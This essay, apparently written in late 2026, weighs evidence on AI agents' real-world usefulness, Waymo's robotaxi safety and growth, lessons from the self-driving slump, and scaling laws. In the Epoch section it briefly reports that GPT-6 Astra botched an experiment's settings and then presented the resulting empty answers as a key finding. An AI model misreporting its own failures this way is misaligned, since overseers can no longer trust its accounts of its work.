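Some critics think Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam complains that the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside can check whether its agents do better on its own staff's work. A large lead is possible, but it can't count as evidence against Naam until Anthropic releases such data.

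The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in Naam's title. Anyone who reads METR's chart as showing how long a task they can hand over without checking on it will overestimate that length, probably by a factor of ten or more. But this doesn't make the chart wrong about the tasks it covers, and the internal data don't show that progress has been slow.

### Work that needs judgment

Agents tend to do worst on tasks where a good answer is hard to define. In November, Kinniment and colleagues included some of these among METR's new tasks, choosing ones that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America, models designed the tests that METR's staff found useless, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily use automatic checks to train a model to choose a research direction, since it may take months to learn whether the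 choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Epoch AI came closer to testing an ordinary job by asking models to do its own staff's work. The first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Staff marked each result against a list of what they would require from a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

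A score of 65% does not mean that two thirds of the job is done, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, it had many examples to follow, but its chart was too crowded to read easily.

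The next round, with newer models, followed within a month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two have similar scores on the ECI. So an index of benchmarks can miss a large difference in useful work. The result also slightly supports the idea that Anthropic is ahead, though not by the factor of 30 or more that would answer Naam. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

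Epoch's standard works as a threshold, so progress looks slower than it is until a model passes, and then it looks sudden. If a model improves from 65% to 82%, someone still has to check everything, so the saving is limited. Once a model passes the threshold, people can hand the work over to it almost at once. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

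Freelance work shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects, together worth $144,000, in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators count a project as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. Eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1% according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Even after this sixfold rise, the agent's work fell short of the professional's on more than four projects in five. Fable 5 is older than the models in Epoch's tests, so the current rate may well be higher.

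Judgment matters even in software, because code can pass every test and still be hard to read, repeat something the program already does, or cause trouble for the next person who edits it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a March research note reporting that maintainers would reject many changes that pass SWE-bench, an older benchmark of repairs to real programs. On 27 October, Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a model's changes on whether a maintainer would merge them into the project. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2, which it released in November, scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison, so about half the time the model's changes still fell short of what a maintainer would accept.

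### METR's trial with software developers

None of these tests measures whether people get more done with AI. METR studied this in 2025 in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools, and they took 19% longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them. The models of that period had horizons of up to about an hour on METR's own tests, so models with respectable test results still slowed these developers down.

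The 2025 result is now out of date. In its report for December 2025 to February 2026, METR concluded from a follow-up study that newer models speed developers up materially. It thinks its raw data probably understate the effect, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to save them a lot of time.

Many developers also now run several agents at once, which can make time per task misleading. If a developer uses three agents to work simultaneously on three tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and all three are finished after two and a half hours, each task has taken 25% longer, but the developer has completed six hours' work. A trial that measured time per task would show a slowdown. METR has called this trial design unreliable and is exploring others, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. OpenAI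 uses a similar method on its own researchers' sessions. Both methods share a weakness, because they rely on an AI system's guess at how long a person would have taken.

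## How well driverless cars drive and how fast the service is growing

Driverless cars are easier to judge than office agents because US law makes companies report their crashes, and California also collects data on their rides and miles. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On city streets, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but its freeway service stopped twice in 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. Its growth in California has slowed since the spring.

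### Who is responsible for the driving

Driver assistance ranges from software that only keeps a car in its lane to supervised self-driving, in which the software also makes turns on city streets while a person stays ready to take over. Tesla sells the best-known supervised system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), to car owners. In a driverless service, nobody in the car can take over, so the software has to handle its own failures, usually by pulling over or stopping.

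Miles driven with a supervisor are weak evidence of how safe a car would be without one. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the supervisor catches 99 out of 100. The car then crashes once in a million miles, which looks excellent, but the same software driving alone would crash a hundred times as often.

When a Waymo car's software can't determine how to proceed, perhaps because cones block the lane, the car contacts a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. The software still steers and brakes, since a delay in the video link would make remote driving dangerous at speed.

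*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that cars in California stopped and needed remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 206 miles. That is about 4 stops for every 100 rides, but many of the stops involved empty cars. If the stops were spread evenly over all miles, about one passenger in fifty would have needed remote help during an average ride of 4.25 miles. Even at five minutes a stop, which is only a guess, remote staff would have spent a total of about 150 hours a day helping more than 2,000 cars, so they can't be doing most of the driving. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the cars were not getting more independent by this measure.

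### The crash record on city streets

Waymo's newest crash comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 1,020 crashes in which someone was hurt. Its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer, counting crashes regardless of fault. They had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, a difference of 95%. They also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

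The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that federal researchers think people don't report to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller, but still about 74%.

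| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

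Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar everywhere, while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for over half of the crashes that human drivers would have had, and without it the overall reduction falls to about 73%. When Waymo published its previous comparison in June, it quoted Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, who thought the consistency across locations strengthened the conclusions (Waymo, 2026).

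The largest gain is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88, and now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. A robotaxi can avoid running a red light but can do much less to avoid being hit from behind by an inattentive driver. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, which reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a crash in Austin in which a front wheel came off.

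Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. By the usual statistical method, a count of three is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate Waymo's record would include only about three.

The comparison group also includes all local drivers, even those who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars with poor brakes. That is the right group for judging whether robotaxis would make a city's streets safer. The comparison doesn't show whether a robotaxi is safer than a sober taxi driver in a new car, and Waymo points out that no public data exist for taxi drivers. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages, and crash rates are generally higher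 late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are also concerned that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance.

An independent study also found that Waymo crashed less than human drivers, but the reduction was smaller. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo did not open its Austin service to the general public until 2025, so the study probably had few miles there, and Waymo's own figures now show an 84% reduction in injury crashes in the city. The two comparisons count different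 kinds of crash, so the 68% and 82% figures could both be right.

In September, Waymo called its data "unequivocal," which is close to fair for injuries on the city streets it covers. But Waymo leaves out freeways, where its worst failures of 2026 happened.

### Freeways, construction zones and emergency crews

Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes these incidents. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). A recall for a software fault usually means an update, so the cars don't have to go to a garage. Freeway rides returned gradually from the end of July.

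The problem came back within months. On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continues to test there with specialists behind the wheel. This was the second halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

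Waymo says that its cars hit nothing in the construction zones and that nobody was hurt. Many dangerous mistakes don't cause a crash, so a crash record can't reveal this kind of failure early. Construction zones also make up a small share of driving, so a car can handle them badly and still have an excellent average record. The workers in them have little protection from a car at freeway speed. The fault returned after a recall, which suggests that it is hard to fix or that Waymo's tests before the July restart did not cover enough of the ways a road crew can close a lane.

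*Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) links the halt to trouble with emergency vehicles as well as construction zones. Federal regulators have also pressed the industry about driverless cars that obstruct emergency crews. Stopping is usually the safest response when a car's software can't interpret a situation, but a car that stops in front of a fire engine can lead to a death without being in a crash. A human driver would see a firefighter waving and back up, while a robotaxi may have to wait for a remote worker, a delay that could be serious for an ambulance.

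### How fast the service is growing

California is the best place to measure growth because its Public Utilities Commission publishes Waymo's figures every quarter. Hubbard found that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was a record and 50% more than in September 2025, but only 8% above April's weekly peak of 330,400. Growth of 8% every five months would amount to about 20% a year.

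The freeway pause probably explains part of the slowdown. Weekly rides averaged about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then rose by about 24% in September, after freeway service had started to return. Rides from July through September totaled 4.08 million, 3% fewer than in the previous quarter. September may therefore be closer to the underlying trend than the summer was, but it is a single month, and Waymo's freeway service stopped again in November.

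Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave fewer rides. They drove about 8.2 miles per ride, up from 6.7. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, and more than four fifths of the additional miles were empty. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the partial return of freeways may have left them badly placed. The first explanation would be a small case of overbuilding. The second would be an investment, and the empty share should fall once the new areas open.

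Collisions fell from 291 to 201. The new rate, 6.0 per million miles, is the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data. It is much higher than Waymo's injury rate because the state counts any contact, however slight. Extra empty miles may explain some of the improvement, since driving may be easier without passengers asking to stop at busy kerbs. They can't explain all of it, because collisions per ride also fell by about 29%.

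Outside California the numbers are less certain. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week nationally in February and had set a goal of one million a week in 2026. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, estimated the national total at about 4 million a month, which would nearly meet the goal. But Herger assumed 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, which is close to the total for all of California.

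Herger's list of fleets allows a better estimate. Waymo had at least 3,800 cars at the start of September, about 55% of them in California. If cars elsewhere were as busy, California's 357,000 weekly rides would imply about 650,000 nationally. Mileage gives a lower figure. Waymo said in June that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and California accounted for about 2.5 million a week over the summer, which would put the national total nearer 560,000 rides. Both methods are rough, and cars in newly opened cities probably carry fewer passengers. On either estimate, Waymo would have to increase its weekly rides by more than half between September and December to reach a million, and it now has to do so without using freeways, so it will very likely miss the goal.

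Waymo is still expanding quickly, from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 by November. In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By then its cars had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). This is real progress after the failed forecasts of the 2010s. But new territory is a poor measure of demand. In the third quarter, the area in Waymo's California filing more than tripled, to 6,298 census tracts, while rides fell.

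### Tesla and the Chinese companies

Tesla has far more miles than Waymo, but a person supervised nearly all of them. In October 2025 it reported more than 6 billion miles by customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla told investors that its own ride service had covered about a quarter of a million miles in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat, and more than a million in the Bay Area with a person behind the wheel. The Austin cars generally had an employee in the passenger seat who could stop them, so those miles were not driverless in the sense that Waymo's are.

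In China, Baidu was already close to Waymo's scale. Its Apollo Go service reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai had nearly a thousand robotaxis that autumn and was aiming for more than 3,000 by the end of 2026, while WeRide had about 750. Fleet size is a less informative measure than driverless rides, because a fleet may include cars that still carry a safety driver. All these figures are a year old, and fleets can double in that time.

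### Scaling laws for driving models

Language models have improved partly because developers can predict how much additional compute will improve them. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel, Ettinger and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) tests whether the same is true of driving. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. The researchers trained models of different sizes on 500,000 hours of driving. Each model used the recent movements of the vehicles and people in a scene to predict what they would do next, one short step at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word.

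The error fell as a power law, which in its simplest form is

*L* = *a* *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the error, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. If ten times the compute cut the error by 10%, a hundred times the compute would cut it by 19%. These percentages are only an illustration, but they show why progress along a power law is both predictable and expensive.

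Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of data. For each tenfold increase in compute, a developer should make the model about four times as large and use about two and a half times as much data. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that a smaller model could compete with a larger one if it generated many possible futures and grouped similar ones together, but beyond a certain point the larger model made better use of the computing power. This matters because a car has limited computing power on board and only a fraction of a second to choose a path.

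In the simplest test, the model predicts what happened in a recording, and its mistakes have no consequences. The researchers also ran simulations in which the model's choices changed what happened next, so a small error could grow into a large one. Prediction error fell with scale, and results in the simulations improved too, which is stronger evidence of better driving than the fall in prediction error alone.

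Even so, we can't use the study to predict how many miles a car will go between dangerous mistakes. The error is an average over all the driving in the data, so an unusual lane closure contributes almost nothing to it. A model could get better at predicting traffic on ordinary streets and still misread the cones on a freeway ramp. More compute may help with rare events too, but developers would also need enough examples of them, from the road or from simulation, and a reliable way to test the result.

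### What the service costs

In February investors put $16 billion into Waymo at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October Waymo took out its first large loan, of $5 billion. Alphabet reports Waymo's profits only as part of a division called Other Bets. In the third quarter of 2026 that division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier (Joshua Hong, 2026, *The Alphabet division that houses Waymo brought in $372 million last quarter*). Alphabet can easily afford this, since it made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the same quarter, though its shareholders had just reacted badly to how much it spends, mostly on AI data centres.

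The division also contains other businesses, including an internet service, so nobody outside Alphabet can tell how much of its loss or revenue comes from Waymo. The division's revenue rose by only 8% in a year when Waymo's third-quarter rides in California rose by 53%, so either the other businesses shrank or Waymo earned much less per ride. Even if all the division's revenue came from Waymo, the February valuation would be about 85 times annual sales at the current rate.

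That valuation depends on enormous growth. If investors would eventually pay 25 times annual profit for a mature robotaxi company, Waymo would need to earn about $5 billion a year to be worth $126 billion. At a profit of $5 per ride, that would take a billion rides a year, or about 19 million a week, roughly 30 times as many as it gives now. Investors who must wait years for those profits would need even more rides to earn a return.

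Costs per ride should fall as cars get cheaper and each remote worker looks after more of them. But in California over the summer, the miles driven per ride rose from 6.7 to 8.2, which pushes costs up because a car costs money to run even when it is empty. If a mile of driving cost one dollar, the increase would add $1.50 to the cost of each ride, or 30% of the $5 profit in the example.

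## What the earlier self-driving slump implies for language models

Waymo's service arrived years later than the car industry had promised, and most of its early rivals closed or sold their self-driving units in the meantime. People who doubt the AI boom often bring up this history. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) compared the mood in AI to the mood in self-driving in 2018, when he and many others thought driverless cars were about to become a large business.

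### The boom and slump of 2015 to 2024

In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted full autonomy in about two years. Ford promised in August 2016 to have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers by 2021, and a month later Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. General Motors planned to launch a robotaxi service in 2019. In May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. More than eight years later, Waymo's whole fleet was about 3,800 cars.

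In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reviewed twenty predictions that executives made in this period. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true.

Investors had bet billions of dollars on these dates. Toyota, SoftBank and others valued Uber's self-driving unit at $7.25 billion in 2019. Less than two years later, Uber handed the unit to a start-up, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. GM's Cruise lasted longest. Its investors included Honda, Microsoft and SoftBank, and its valuation reached $30 billion. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not fully disclose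 what had happened, and California suspended its permits. GM ended the robotaxi project in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

Self-driving technology kept improving during the slump. Waymo's reports to California regulators give the distance its test cars drove between disengagements, when the software gives up control or the safety driver takes over. That distance rose from about 1,200 miles in the 2015 report to about 30,000 in the 2020 report. Companies have some freedom over which interventions they report, so the figures are rough, but a 24-fold rise is too large to dismiss. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

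Opinion of self-driving cars was near its lowest just before Waymo's robotaxi service grew rapidly. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) described sceptics who felt vindicated because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. It also quoted Brooks's warning that an AI winter, a period when money and interest leave the field, might be "just around the corner". Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. Hubbard counted about 357,000 a week in California alone in September 2026.

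Even investors who picked the right company could pay too much for it. Morgan Stanley analysts valued Waymo at $175 billion in 2018. Its valuation in February 2026 was $126 billion, so anyone who had bought at the analysts' figure would still have had a loss more than seven years later. Outside investors who bought in 2021, at a valuation of about $30 billion, have seen it roughly quadruple.

### The march of nines

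In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained why self-driving cars have taken so long. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Karpathy calls progress a "march of nines", in which each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. A good demonstration needs only one nine. He recalls that his team got through two or three in his five years at Tesla.

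Suppose a robotaxi fails once in 100 trips and its developer wants to reduce that to once in 100,000. That requires three more nines of reliability, and at Tesla's pace, each nine takes about two years.

| Years of work | Trips per failure | Success rate | Failures per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.99% | 100 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 99.999% | 10 |

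Failures fall by 9,000 per million trips in the first two years and by only 90 per million in the last two. A passenger who takes two trips a day would see a failure every seven weeks at the start and every 137 years at the end.

The failures that remain have rarer causes, so finding them takes more driving, real or simulated. A developer needs about 300 trips without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100, and about 300,000 for the same confidence that it is below one in 100,000. The work per nine can therefore stay constant only if the fleet or the simulator grows about tenfold each time. Karpathy's rule is one engineer's rule of thumb, and his estimate of Tesla's pace was vague. Waymo's disengagement figures suggest a somewhat slower pace, since a 24-fold gain in five years is about 1.4 nines.

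As a formula, the failure rate after *t* years is

*f* = *f*₀ × 10^(−*t*/τ)

where *f*₀ is the starting rate and τ is the time each nine takes. With τ at two years, failures halve about every seven months. The march of nines is therefore steady exponential improvement, like the trend on METR's chart. It seems slow because a car needs so many nines before the driver can get out.

A similar calculation for language models gives faster progress. On METR's usual curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon fails about one in 18 one-hour tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, the failure rate on those tasks would fall tenfold about every 14 months, reaching one in 1,000 after about two years. This is probably optimistic, because the 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data moved little in 2026.

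### Testing the comparison

As early as 2019, Brooks linked delays in self-driving cars to delays in artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. Musk was then promising a million self-driving cars within about a year. The usual argument is that dependable driving came about a decade after impressive demonstrations, that language models are now at the demonstration stage, and that wide automation is therefore about a decade away.

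The figure of a decade depends on which start and end dates one picks. In about 2014, Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. It took six years from that ride to reach a public service in Phoenix, and twelve to reach more than ten cities. Counting from 1986, when Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself, the Phoenix service took 34 years. Karpathy doesn't consider the work finished even now, because he thinks the cars are too few, the service is uneconomical and remote staff still help too much. With dates this uncertain, the history of self-driving cars can't support a precise forecast for language models.

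The claim that language models are at the demonstration stage is about half right, because it holds for most work that nobody checks, but they are already a product for work that someone does check. The episode notes of Lee and Ball's podcast *AI Summer* compare ChatGPT's early demonstrations, which convinced many people that human-level intelligence was close, to Google's early driverless cars. If ChatGPT's release in November 2022 corresponds to Karpathy's ride, the decade ends in late 2032. But a car that can complete only half its trips alone still needs a driver on all of them, while an agent that succeeds at half its tasks can still save time if checking is quick.

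The argument also assumes that other jobs need to be done as reliably as driving. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks most don't. Most driving is easy, and the priority is avoiding mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. Software engineers, by contrast, can test and reconsider their code before anyone uses it.

Retrying can even replace years of work on reliability. If a model has a 50% chance of writing a correct proof and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will include a correct one 99.9% of the time, and Lean will identify it. A car gets only one attempt at a junction. In practice, a model's attempts are not independent, since it fails some tasks every time. The checker also has to be good. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 100. If the model is right half the time, about one in 100 accepted answers will be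 wrong. To reduce that to one in 100,000, the checker would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 100,000. Where nothing like Lean exists, rare failures therefore remain a problem even with checking.

Driving errors can kill, and Cruise did not survive the aftermath of a single crash. Software mistakes are usually easier to undo, but Karpathy thinks the difference is smaller than it seems, because one security hole can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and that an agent coding nonstop would do the equivalent amount of work much sooner. Even at 99.999% reliability, a company running 100,000 unsupervised jobs a day would average one failure a day.

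Test scores reveal little about rare failures. Vance notes in *Humans are very reliable agents* that benchmarks measure average performance, and thinks this is the main reason self-driving seemed stuck while other areas of AI advanced rapidly. An essay in Communications of the ACM predicts that the unusual situations that delayed driverless cars will also cause problems for automated doctors and home robots.

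A rare event can also affect every copy of a system at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The software could treat these as four-way stops, but it sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a remote worker. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and Brooks describes junctions full of stationary Waymos. A business with a few people supervising thousands of AI agents could face a similar backlog whenever something unusual makes all the agents need help at once.

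Patel also repeated an objection more favourable to language models, that much of the long wait for driverless cars was spent developing perception and common sense, which today's models get from their general training. Moving into a new occupation might then be more like taking a robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Waymo's expansion in 2026 shows how quickly a robotaxi service can grow once the basic system works. Karpathy was not sure that models get so much from general training, and Epoch's tests of its own staff's work support his doubt so far.

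Software can reach every customer on the day of its release, with no cars to build or streets to map. This gives language models an advantage over robotaxis, but a smaller one than it seems. Lee and Ball's notes list data-centre construction and the slowness of large organisations among the obstacles to using language models, and better models won't remove either quickly.

### The bets and their results

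In November 2010 Lee bet the writer Ryan Avent $500 that self-driving cars would not be ready by the time Avent's infant daughter turned 16. Under the strict terms in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), Avent would win only if someone without a licence could get into a commercially available car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia and nap until it arrived, with nobody guiding the car from inside or remotely. The bet came due in March 2026 and Lee won, as he reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

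Lee's win is weaker evidence for pessimism than it looks. Nobody offered that trip, but driverless taxis had carried the public in Phoenix since 2020, even though Lee had doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s. According to the podcast notes, he also won for the wrong reasons. He had expected timid regulators to delay the technology and guessed that an authoritarian Asian country would allow it first, but logistics and unusual road situations did more to slow Waymo.

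Another bet is still open. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood bet fellow programmer John Carmack $10,000 for charity that cars able to drive themselves in all conditions will not be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. Even if Waymo serves every large American city by then, Atwood could still win if its cars cannot drive in heavy snow.

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year. One of his robotaxi predictions was far too pessimistic. He expected no major US city to have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but Waymo had something that looked and felt like one in San Francisco eight years earlier. Brooks concedes this, but adds that people had expected cars that needed no remote help.

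Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. In mid-2026, he declared in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that this prediction was correct, 18 months early, because he did not see how Waymo could double its cities in 2026 and then quintuple them in 2027. Waymo grew from five cities at the end of 2025 to 15 metropolitan areas by November. Tripling again would bring it to 45, so Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

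In most of his predictions, he says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which is correct whether it happens a year later or never. His good score shows that he was right to distrust the schedules of 2017, but it is much weaker evidence that he can tell how long a technology will take.

In early 2016, Christiano began making about a dozen even-odds bets that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He put the probability at 60%. He lost because only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline. He now thinks that 30% to 40% would have been reasonable, and that 10% would have been about as bad a forecast as 60%.

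When he conceded, Christiano guessed that self-driving service would take another two and a half years to reach ten of the 50 largest cities, which meant about January 2026. Waymo passed ten cities of any size between February and early September of that year, when Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the total at 14. Some of these cities had waiting lists. Dallas kept one until August, and Waymo announced in October that anyone could now ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (*From the road*, 2026). The second forecast therefore seems to have missed by months, compared with about three years for the first.

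Christiano drew only a modest lesson about AI from losing the bet, partly because insiders had thought him too optimistic about self-driving cars but thought him too cautious about AI. The three people he knew who worked on self-driving thought his 2016 odds were crazy. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that AI would have the economic impact of cheap simulated human experts by July 2033, and the researchers he most respected thought that was too low. This difference is real but should be discounted somewhat, because the engineers who doubted driverless cars were arguing against their own industry's hopes, while many AI researchers have careers and shares that depend on their optimism being right.

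## What drives capability growth and what could slow it

Most people who expect rapid progress to continue reason from what goes into the models. Their argument has three premises:

1. The inputs to AI, such as chips, data and research, have grown exponentially.
2. Capability has risen along with them.
3. The inputs can keep growing at something like this pace for several more years.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* defends the third premise in detail and finds that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all stay on trend until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a break from the trend are a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which would speed growth up.

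### The scaling law for pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well it predicts by its loss on text it has not seen. To calculate the loss, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of zero.

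In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a scaling law for this loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that remains no matter how large *N* and *D* become, because text is not perfectly predictable. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a model ten times as large trained on ten times the data needs a hundred times the compute.

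| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 0.45 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Each row uses a hundred times as much compute as the one above and gains half as much. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires a larger multiple of compute. Starting from the 10-billion-parameter model, the first 0.1 reduction in loss takes about 5.5 times as much compute, the second multiplies that by another 10, and the third by another 34.

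This doesn't show that capability will plateau, because no formula converts loss into capability. A small fall in loss may be the difference between a model that can't finish a proof and one that can.

### Where recent gains came from

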